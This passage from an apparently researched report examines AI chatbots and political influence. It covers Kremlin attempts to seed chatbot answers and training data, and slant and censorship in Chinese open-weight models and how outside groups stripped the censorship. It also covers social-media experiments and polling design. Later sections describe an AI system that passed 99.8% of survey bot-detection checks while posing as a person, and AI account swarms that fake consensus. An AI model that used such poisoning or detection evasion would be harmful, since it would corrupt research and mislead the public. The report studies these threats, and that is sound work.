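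Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the network has not succeeded in manipulating chatbots, and that gaps in reliable information are the larger problem. They argue that a network trying to exploit those gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this one copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps without targeting them. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that someone who asks an ordinary question about the war will seldom encounter the network's claims. The Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung, which Alyukov and colleagues cite, also reported that the attempt to infiltrate chatbots had mostly failed.

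Neither test shows much about training data. In NewsGuard's report, published in early March 2025, a chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February. It must have found the article through web search, because no company would have trained a model on it and released that model within two weeks. The Pravda network's articles may also have entered training data, directly or through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users attach to posts. So far, though, there is stronger evidence for unplanned influence on training than for apparently deliberate influence.

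### What developers can filter out

A company can stop its chatbot from citing a website by blocking the site in search. Removing what a model has already learned is harder, so a developer has to filter the text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded EU-sanctioned websites, including the Pravda network, from its training data. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way.

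Such a list catches only the websites on it. NewsGuard notes that the network keeps adding new ones and that its stories also appear on the sites it copies. The Chinese results suggest this is a serious limit. Only 12% of the matching pages in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would have kept most of the state's wording. Matching the text itself would catch more, but the developer would need a collection of scripted articles to compare it with and would have to decide which governments' media to treat as propaganda.

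A country might instead hope to protect itself with a model adapted to its own language and culture. In *Friend or Foe*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Google's open-weight Gemma 3 and three models that other developers had adapted from it, two for Ukrainian users and one for Russian users. They asked all four about ten disputed wartime subjects, such as Crimea and the killings at Bucha, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. A Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. The text used for the adaptation, the languages it covered and the format of the question mattered more than which country's users the model was meant for. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the results show that a model adapted for a country still needs to be tested in each language its users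 speak.

### What outsiders could and could not measure

Waight and colleagues detected the influence of state-controlled media without access to any company's training data, mainly by asking models the same question in two languages. Few users do this. Someone who asks in Turkmen about Turkmenistan's government sees only one answer, and nothing in it indicates that asking in English would have produced a more critical one.

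Comparing a model's answers across languages could also stop working. A company could translate every question into English before its model answered, or train the model to give similar answers in every language. An auditor would then find no gap, even though the state's text could still be affecting the answers. The comparison would also miss any influence that was equally strong in every language from the start. Testing for memorised phrases would still help in that case, as would publishing the training data.

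None of these studies measured whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. Persuasion experiments make some effect plausible, but most tested chatbots that were instructed to argue for a side. People who live with state media may already have heard the government's case many times, so a chatbot that repeats it may have little further effect on them. It might have more effect on Chinese speakers abroad or readers in Taiwan. How often people see such answers is also uncertain. The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with a question or request about Chinese politics, and WildChat's users are not a random sample.

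An experiment could use the answers the researchers already have to measure the effect on readers. Half the participants would read answers to the Chinese questions and half would read answers to the English ones, all translated into the same language. Both groups would rate China's government right after reading and again some weeks later.

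## The spread of Chinese open-weight models abroad

Chinese companies give away some of the world's most capable open-weight models, and developers in many countries now build on them. This would increase China's influence only if people abroad use the models widely and either the models' answers favour China's government or that government can use other countries' reliance on the models as leverage. The evidence of wide use by software developers is strong. The evidence of slanted answers is good, though the slant depends on the language and on who runs the model. The evidence that China has gained political leverage is weak.

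### How many people use them

Developers share most open-weight models through Hugging Face, a website that counts downloads. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers for 15.8%, according to a Stanford analysis in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The gap now looks much wider. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* that Alibaba's Qwen family of models passed 3 billion Hugging Face downloads in the six months to August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. But Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, published in August 2026, put Qwen's total since its launch at nearly one billion, so the sources must be counting different things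 or one figure is out of date.

Neither figure measures how many people use the models. A download counter goes up whenever software fetches the files, so a company whose servers reload a model every night can add hundreds of downloads, while another company can download it once and serve a million customers.

Looking at what developers build is more informative. South Korean accounts published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were based on Chinese models and 35.9% on American ones, according to a Korean think tank's study that Ma (2026) describes in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*. The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023. However, this measure counts an abandoned experiment the same as a popular product.

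OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, measures traffic in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes. Chinese models processed more than 30% of the tokens used by American companies on the service every week from early February to early July 2026, with a peak of 46%, according to CNBC figures cited in Global Times' *Chinese AI-powered large-language models gain traction among foreign firms*. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that in the week of 5 October, Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens used by all OpenRouter users, about half, while American models processed 19 trillion.

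Chu presents the 172 trillion tokens as worldwide use, but they cover only OpenRouter's traffic, so a 30% or even 50% share of them is not a share of all AI use. The total excludes people who use the ChatGPT app, companies that buy directly from Anthropic, and companies that run Qwen on their own computers. OpenRouter also makes it easy to switch models, so it probably attracts developers looking for a low price. Tokens measure the amount of text, not the number of people, so a program that writes code all night can use more tokens than thousands of people asking about the weather.

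Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates the market share among the general public of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. DeepSeek's estimated share was highest in countries where few people used AI.

| Country, late 2025 | DeepSeek's market share | Working-age people using any generative AI | Implied share using DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
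| China | 89% | 16.3% | 14.5% |
| Belarus | 56% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| Cuba | 49% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Russia | 43% | 8.0% | 3.4% |

The last column is the product of the other two, which is correct only if "market share" means share of users. Microsoft does not define the term or explain how it estimated DeepSeek's share. It estimates overall AI use from data its own products collect, adjusted for each country's devices and internet access.

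Microsoft also estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Bright Simons of IMANI, a think tank in Ghana, objected that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek was getting ahead in Africa, according to *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*.

High use of DeepSeek does not necessarily mean that people prefer it. American services face restrictions in several of the countries where DeepSeek is most popular. ClickOrlando (2026) reports that it also tends to be popular where it is the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei.

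Some people use Chinese models without knowing it. Many of the licences let a company build a product on a Chinese model without saying so, as Colville, Yang and colleagues point out in *Guided Intelligence*, a report by the China Media Project research group. A survey asking people which AI they use would miss these users.

### Answers on subjects that China censors

Chinese law bars AI services from producing content that harms the nation's image or undermines its unity. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* measured one result by testing models in Chinese on 145 sensitive items. The Chinese model BaiChuan refused 60% of the prompts, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The Llama and GPT models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

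Users can at least see a refusal. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes a test in which researchers at the University of Southern California asked R1 more than 600 sensitive questions. R1 left fewer than 2% unanswered, but more than 11% of its answers did not match the question or the reasoning it had written out beforehand, and some read like propaganda. The two studies' refusal rates differ so much probably because they used different questions, versions of DeepSeek and definitions of a refusal.

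A Chinese model's political answers can depend heavily on the language of the question. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a US government test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found that its answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Kenyan using this model in English would therefore see much less of the party's position than a Malaysian using it in Chinese. In an earlier NIST test, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models tested.

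The US government's findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models broadly agree with the academic studies, although the government competes with China and might welcome such findings. It may now be publishing fewer of them. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the commerce secretary about reports that the government's testing centre had stopped releasing these results.

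American models are not a neutral standard either. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compared 19 models without trying to decide which were biased. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in each of the United Nations' six official languages that it supported. Then, in a new conversation, they gave the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person.

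The researchers then compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The Chinese models were more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, while the American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. This comparison does not separate the effect of language from that of the developer's country, but differences between regions remained when the researchers averaged each region's models across languages.

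Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model's ideology appears to reflect its creators' worldview. A slant can also come from training data, including text that governments control, so the creators did not necessarily choose it. Each model judged its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from how the models judged them.

### What happens when others modify the files

DeepSeek's official app has filters that can interrupt or replace an answer, but they don't apply when people run the model on their own computers. The model itself still has restrictions from its training, but developers can change those as well. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two ways outside groups have done this to DeepSeek's R1. Some trained it further on factual answers to questions it used to refuse, and others removed the parts of the model most associated with censorship.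 Both methods reduced refusals and preserved most of the model's abilities.

Researchers disagree about how much slant remains in models that others build from Chinese ones. The American company CTGT trained a smaller model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a technique called distillation. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the smaller model answered that there was. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the smaller model did not inherit the censorship across 152 pairs of prompts. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Naseh and colleagues in which R1's censorship did carry over to models distilled from it. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found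 at least some official Chinese messaging in every model.

These results can all be correct. CTGT tested only one pair of models and designed the smaller one for financial work, so the training material may have contained little about China. Refusals are also easier to remove than slant, because developers can see them. Colville and colleagues report that versions of DeepSeek that no longer refused questions still selected facts in China's favour. A developer who checked only whether a model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre would miss the slant. The tests were qualitative, though, so they do not show how common the problem is. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, whose job is to counter foreign influence operations, funded the work.

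Developers can also add a different slant. Colville and colleagues mention local versions of Chinese models in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates that censored human rights content or promoted a narrower idea of rights. These changes may suit China, which also defines human rights narrowly, but the local authorities benefit most directly.

Many users will never encounter any of this. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology website VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that a company's customers are more likely to ask about their order than about Taiwan.

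### How reliance could become leverage

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese AI with the telephone networks that China has financed abroad. In 2006, the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build one. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost bargaining power and later split a contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some of it.

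Sharma expects dependence on Chinese models to come mainly from updates. A ministry can keep the model it has downloaded, but it will fall behind if it cannot get the next version. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese officials have discussed with Alibaba and other companies whether to keep letting foreigners download their models. If China restricted new versions to friendly countries, it could ask for something in return. Chinese companies were still publishing downloadable models in November 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

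A supplier can also raise prices once switching becomes expensive for its customers. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its paid cloud service. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company.

Technical standards could make it harder to switch away from Chinese AI. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model in a data format intended for the next generation of Chinese chips. If developers in many countries built their software around such formats, they would have a reason to buy those chips. Sharma notes that adapting a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, so no Chinese model has become a standard yet.

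Sharma considers the dependence shallow for now. Global Times reports that the American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June 2026. A customer that can switch suppliers that easily can probably switch again.

### Which models a government can switch off

A supplier's most direct threat is to withdraw the service, which works only if the model runs on the supplier's servers. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5.

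This was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. To get the controls lifted, the company agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

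The dispute was about cybersecurity, and Anthropic's other models remained available, so this was not an attempt to pressure another country. But it showed that the US government can cut off users abroad at very short notice. China could not cut off a foreign ministry that runs a copy of Qwen on its own computers.

Whether a developer can cut off its users depends on where the model runs, not which country it comes from. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, which it cannot recall. But DeepSeek's app depends on the company's servers, so its users in Belarus could lose it overnight. Download counts, though the most impressive figures for Chinese adoption, are therefore a poor measure of who could be cut off.

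### American exports and Chinese diplomacy

Both governments want other countries to rely on their technology. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a programme to promote exports of American AI in complete packages of chips, models and software. Sharma wrote in September 2026 that Washington's export programmes were still "closer to paper than practice". The United States had also given buyers reason to doubt it as a supplier. In January 2025, it issued a rule capping how much computing power developing countries could get, but had dropped it by May.

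China presents itself as a partner to poorer countries. In July 2026, it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, through which it hopes to shape international rules for AI. Chatham House counts 29 founding members, all from what it defines as the Global South, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa and Russia. China has also announced about 5,000 training opportunities through regional bodies such as the African Union.

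Chatham House argues that China's bid to lead on AI rules would gain little support without its popular models. That is plausible, but countries may have joined WAICO for the training, or because they already had close ties with China. According to Colville and colleagues, African leaders had already accepted China's vision of AI security in September 2024, as part of a deal that included help with AI. DeepSeek released R1 the following January, so R1's popularity cannot explain their decision.

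The clearest example of pressure in Sharma's article came from the United States. In 2025, Malaysia announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under US pressure. It still became a founding member of WAICO the next year.

### Why adopters may keep their independence

Malaysia's decisions suggest that governments can deal with both the United States and China without committing to either. Many governments choose Chinese models because they cost little and can run on local computers, which gives the buyer more control than an American service does. Southeast Asia's main regional models are built on both American and Chinese models, and many African projects run on American cloud services. According to Simons, African developers also have their own small language models, such as InkubaLM.

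This independence lasts only while switching suppliers remains easy, and engineers who know only one supplier's tools will find it harder to switch. Sharma reports that Huawei has promised courses for 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. American companies run similar courses. Sharma suggests watching whether Southeast Asian developers stop mixing American and Chinese models.

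### How researchers could detect leverage

Microsoft, Chatham House and Sharma link the popularity of Chinese models to Chinese influence, but none tests whether adoption changed a country's votes, purchases or attitudes.

Votes at the United Nations are public, so researchers could check whether countries side with China more often after adopting its models. They could compare countries that had voted alike in the past but then adopted Chinese models at different rates. Simply comparing heavy users with light users would be misleading, because heavy users such as Belarus, Cuba and Russia were friendly to China long before DeepSeek existed. Researchers would also have to account for Chinese loans and trade.

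Government purchases could provide earlier evidence. A ministry that renewed a contract for Chinese cloud services despite a better offer from a rival might be locked in, or it might simply trust its supplier. To tell which, researchers would need to know what switching would have cost. Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic and Taiwan, by contrast, have restricted DeepSeek on official devices, according to ChinaFile.

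Changes in public attitudes would be hard to see in national polls. In the UK experiments, chatbots told to persuade people moved their views by slightly less than ten points on a 100-point scale, on average. In Belarus, about 4.7% of working-age people use DeepSeek, if Microsoft's figures are right. Even if it made every one of those users ten points more favourable to China, the average for that age group would rise by less than half a point.

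Researchers might get a more sensitive test by comparing owners of phone models on which DeepSeek became the default chatbot with owners of similar models on which it did not. They could survey both groups about their views of China before and after the change. This natural experiment would still need enough people who used the chatbot and asked it about more than everyday tasks.

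## Why surveys and switch-off experiments can miss an effect

To test whether chatbots change people's politics, researchers could block half of a large group of users from using them for a few weeks, then compare the two halves. Researchers have run such experiments with parts of social media, the closest precedent for chatbots, and most found no political effect. A more recent experiment suggests that this kind of test can miss a real effect.

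### Turning a feed algorithm on and off

Social media companies use feed algorithms to choose which posts each user sees, and in what order. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which included posts from accounts they did not follow, and a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run two experiments at once, without X's cooperation.

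The researchers asked active American users which feed they already used, then paid them to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had started on the chronological feed, and the researchers switched the algorithm on for some of them. The rest had started on the algorithmic feed, and the researchers switched it off for some of them. In each group, the people who stayed on their original feed served as the comparison.

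| Change compared with people who did not switch, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
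| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative, but switching it off did not make them more liberal. None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant. The switch-off experiment had about three times as many participants as the switch-on experiment, so a small sample does not explain this. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

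Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. The algorithm showed users somewhat more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and far fewer posts from news organisations (11% of the feed, compared with 27%). People who were new to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. After the seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore still sees much of the content it led them to.

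The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect, because nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and better educated, on average, and used X more often. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they accept that unmeasured differences in personality could partly explain it.

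### Why Meta's experiments found so little

Meta and a group of academics ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023), and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological feed had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

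In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 54% to 36% for some of their 23,377 participants. They found no measurable change in any of eight political attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* also reports a null result after removing political ads for six weeks before the election.

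All three experiments took something away from people who were already using Facebook. If the site had influenced them in earlier years, both the treatment and comparison groups would have carried that influence into the experiment. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not capture such effects, and call for experiments on new users. When they compared newer and longer-term users, they found no sign that the results differed.

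The results from X and Facebook also conflict less than they seem to. The Facebook researchers mostly measured polarisation, which did not change on X either. An algorithm that moves people in both parties to the right can leave the gap between them unchanged. The effects were also small and easy to miss. Switching on X's algorithm moved opinion by 0.12 standard deviations across all the questions about policy and current events, and Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of that size or larger.

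Leaving a site altogether may have more effect, because people then stop seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced polarisation, and another in which deactivating it before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump. The 2020 result is only weak support for their explanation, because it did not reach the level of certainty its researchers had set in advance.

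The comparison group in Guess's experiment was also supposed to see Facebook's normal algorithm instead of a chronological feed, but Meta altered the algorithm for part of that time. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election, partly to make unreliable news less visible. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during that period. Researchers who compared users of a chatbot with non-users would face the same risk, since companies often change their chatbots without announcing it.

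Taking something away does sometimes reveal an effect. In 2024, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, according to Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*. People who saw fewer hostile and antidemocratic posts became about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became colder by a similar amount. The experiment changed how much hostility people saw regardless of who posted it, so the accounts they already followed could not cancel out the treatment as easily.

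### What taking a chatbot away would measure

Suppose that using a chatbot for two years has moved people's average opinion from 50 to 52 on a 100-point scale. Half of them then stop using it for seven weeks. If they keep their new views, both halves still average 52, and the experiment shows no difference. If a quarter of the change fades, the difference is half a point. The experiment measures how much of the effect wears off in seven weeks, plus any further change in the half who kept using the chatbot. That may be very different from the size of the original effect.

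This matters less if the effects of chatbots fade quickly. In most of the persuasion experiments, more than half of the effect faded within about a month. If everyday influence faded at the same rate, a seven-week break would reveal much of it. Switch-off experiments are most likely to miss effects that people's habits sustain. A chatbot might introduce someone to a news site that they keep reading, or help them join a campaign group that keeps emailing them.

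Giving a chatbot to people who have never used one would avoid this problem, but they are becoming harder to find. Those who remain may also respond differently from early adopters, for instance because they distrust the technology.

### When the comparison group is affected too

Chatbots may influence even a well-chosen comparison group. Someone who never uses a chatbot may hear from a sister what one told her about rent control. Researchers call it spillover when a treatment given to some people also affects others who did not receive it. Iyer notes that the Facebook experiment had the same problem. People with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were still algorithmic.

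Comparing the two groups gives

measured difference = effect on users − effect on non-users.

Suppose half the population uses a chatbot that moves its users' opinions by four points, and those users influence everyone else enough to move them by one. The measured difference between users and non-users is then three points. A researcher who ignored this spillover would multiply three by one half and estimate that public opinion had moved by 1.5 points, when it had actually moved by 2.5, the average of four and one. If non-users moved as far as users, the measured difference would be zero, however large the shift.

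Spillover can also make an effect look larger than it is. If people who dislike AI react against what chatbot users tell them, the two groups' views diverge, and the difference between them exceeds the chatbots' effect on users.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing whole communities, because most conversations that spread an effect then happen within the treated group. They would need some towns to have the chatbot and others to go without it.

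### Fox News arrives one town at a time

Cable television once provided a comparison of this kind. Fox News, a channel well to the right of its main American competitors, launched in October 1996, but cable households could watch it only if their local cable company carried it. Most towns had only one cable company, with room for a limited number of channels, and the companies signed contracts with Fox at different times. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company with an early contract, offered the channel in about a third of its towns. Adelphia, which had signed late, offered it in fewer than one in twelve.

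DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* (2007) compared changes in the presidential vote from 1996 to 2000 across 9,256 towns. The Republican share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News than in similar towns that did not. Nationally, this amounted to about 200,000 votes, probably enough to decide the very close 2000 election.

Towns with Fox News might have been turning Republican anyway. DellaVigna and Kaplan looked at elections held before the channel existed and found that the towns that later received it had not been moving to the right faster than the others. The result still depends on how researchers adjust for differences between towns, since those with Fox News were more than twice as large on average. In an earlier draft of their paper, DellaVigna and Kaplan had found no effect.

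The study uses the votes of whole towns, so its estimate includes any effect on people who heard about Fox News from a neighbour who watched it. It would miss influence that spread between towns, which would make the estimate too low.

Chatbots offer few comparisons like this, because a company can release one to most of the world on the same day. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, all its customers lost the model at once, so no group still had it to serve as a comparison. There are partial exceptions, such as countries that block a chatbot or phones that come with one. A chatbot's answers can also change within a week and differ between users, whereas Fox News kept the same broad slant from year to year.

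A company could create its own comparison group by withholding a new feature from a random set of users from the start. Twitter (now X) did this with its feed algorithm. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that the company kept a control group of nearly 2 million daily users on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. This result is about what people saw, but a company could also survey both groups about their views. A chatbot company could do the same with a feature such as memory, though spillover would remain.

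### How many people a survey needs

Without a comparison group, researchers can still ask the public the same question before and after a chatbot becomes popular. To detect a change of d in support for a candidate, each of the two surveys needs about

n = 3.92 ÷ d²

people. The formula assumes simple random samples and support near 50%. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number 3.92 comes from those choices. The false-alarm limit contributes 1.96 and the 80% chance contributes 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.84. Random variation in the two samples then contributes a factor of one half.

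| Change in support | People needed in each survey |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1,568 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |
| 0.5 points | 156,800 |
| 0.2 points | 980,000 |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many people. Two surveys the size of Pew's in October 2026, with 5,273 people each, could reliably detect a change of about 2.7 points. The change in the last row matches the upper estimate for Fox News's effect on the national vote in 2000. DellaVigna and Kaplan could detect that effect, which was too small for any ordinary poll to find, because they had vote counts from thousands of towns.

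In Rivera's election, 2,500 votes, a quarter of a percentage point of the total, could have changed the winner. A pollster would have had to interview hundreds of thousands of the million voters twice to detect a change that small.

Interviewing the same people twice requires far fewer people than interviewing a new sample each time, because most people give the same answer both times. If 5% change their answer, in one direction or the other, about 3,900 people are enough to detect a net change of one percentage point. But some people drop out between interviews, and they may differ politically from those who stay.

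Real surveys are also less precise than the formula implies, because many people refuse to take part and pollsters must adjust for missing groups. If the kind of person who answers polls changes between the two surveys, support can appear to move when nobody has changed their mind, and a larger sample does not correct this. Surveys also do not identify the cause of a change. A one-point change over two years could come from chatbots, inflation or a new party leader.

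### Surveys that AI systems answer

Many pollsters now recruit people online, where AI could answer in a person's place. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI system that answered surveys as an invented person and kept its answers consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. When Westwood told it to favour one party, it did so in its answers while still reporting a plausible mix of party loyalties.

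Westwood then examined seven national polls, averaging about 1,600 respondents each, from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 false responses would have changed which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

These numbers are small mainly because the polls were close. Adding 16 false supporters of one candidate to a poll of 1,600 changes the gap by about one point, whether a person or an AI invents them. AI makes them cheap to invent, but someone would still have to open accounts with the polling company and get them selected for the right poll. Westwood expects the greatest risk in surveys that anyone can join, and thinks that polls which choose people by random telephone number or postal address are probably immune.

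In *Reply to Westwood*, survey researchers Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that this does not show that real polls are contaminated, because completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity for months while a company checks devices, past behaviour and suspicious patterns across accounts. They also object that Westwood did not release the code, so others cannot check the result. One of them works for the recruitment website Prolific, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

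A Prolific-funded study found that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses supplied by 12 companies looked automated, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The figure for Amazon's Mechanical Turk was 16%. Westwood objected that outsiders could not test Prolific's detection tool.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried their own tests on 211 people whom they watched answer in person. Only 2.4% failed, while online failure rates ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of the online failures may have been people who looked up or pasted their answers, so the figures are not exact counts of AI systems. But this study deserves more weight than Prolific's because the team published its data and materials, so other researchers can check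 the result.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that many sophisticated systems escaped their tests, although one commercial system passed about a third of the time when a person helped it. The only system they never detected was designed by someone with full knowledge of the tests, and it cost more to run than the survey paid. That would deter someone who wanted the money, but it might not deter a government that wanted to change a poll's results.

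People also use chatbots to help them answer surveys. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. This does not prove that they used AI, but if many people submit a chatbot's words as their own, any slant in the chatbot will appear in the survey results. Researchers could then report that the public had moved towards the chatbot's position when nobody's views had changed.

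Even a small share of false responses matters when the change being measured is small. If true support for a candidate is 50% and 1% of the sample falsely claims to support them, the poll will show 50.5%. Detecting a real change of half a percentage point would take 156,800 honest respondents in each survey. Interviewing more people would not remove the error if the share of false responses stayed the same.

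### Accounts that imitate public opinion

Journalists and politicians also judge public opinion by what people post online, which is easier to fake than a poll. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) that one operator could soon run thousands of AI accounts that behave like different people. Older networks of automated accounts tended to repeat the same text, which made them fairly easy to spot. The new accounts could join separate communities, adapt to each one and support one another's claims.

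They think the main danger is "synthetic consensus", a false impression that many independent people agree. AI accounts that create this impression could influence even someone who has never used a chatbot, because people are often swayed by what others seem to think. The accounts could also mislead researchers. The study of Reddit after ChatGPT's release, for example, had no reliable way to tell which comments a person had written, so a network of AI accounts would have looked like a change in users' opinions.

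It is unclear how common these networks are. Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* predicts that they will be the next generation of influence operations. The reviews that found little AI-generated disinformation in the 2024 elections mostly counted viral posts, so they could have missed a network whose accounts each wrote ordinary comments for a small audience. Suspicious accounts can also turn out to be human. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that when the researcher Leib Litman investigated apparent bots in online surveys, many were people abroad who filled in questionnaires for money.

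Among other defences, Schroeder and colleagues propose looking for agreement that is statistically unlikely among independent people, such as hundreds of unconnected accounts adopting the same position within an hour. Genuine campaigns can produce similar patterns when supporters share a message. To tell genuine campaigns from fake ones, investigators would need records that mostly only the platforms hold, and Bagchi and colleagues note that X and Reddit have become less open to researchers.

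## What the cases share and which indicators would show a shift

The cases so far involve different routes to political power, and researchers measured their effects in different units. The table compares them and includes Fox News as an example from an older medium.

| Case | Route | Who could gain | Measured effect | Who noticed | Unmeasured link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots told to argue | Deliberate persuasion | Whoever writes the instructions | 2–3 points out of 100 on US candidates, about 9 on UK policies | Researchers, and participants who knew the aim | Whether unpaid voters would keep talking |
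| US midterms, 2026 | Slant that nobody ordered | Slightly, each user's own party | Memory moved ChatGPT's replies by 0.10 standard deviations | Researchers | Votes |
| Everyday use | Latent persuasion | The side a model leans towards | 0.10 points on a scale from 1 to 5 after an ordinary AI summary | Few users, even when a writing assistant was strongly slanted | Months of repeated use |
| Changes to Grok | Control of a chatbot | xAI and its owner | More than half of 41 answers moved right | Users, often within days | Readers' opinions |
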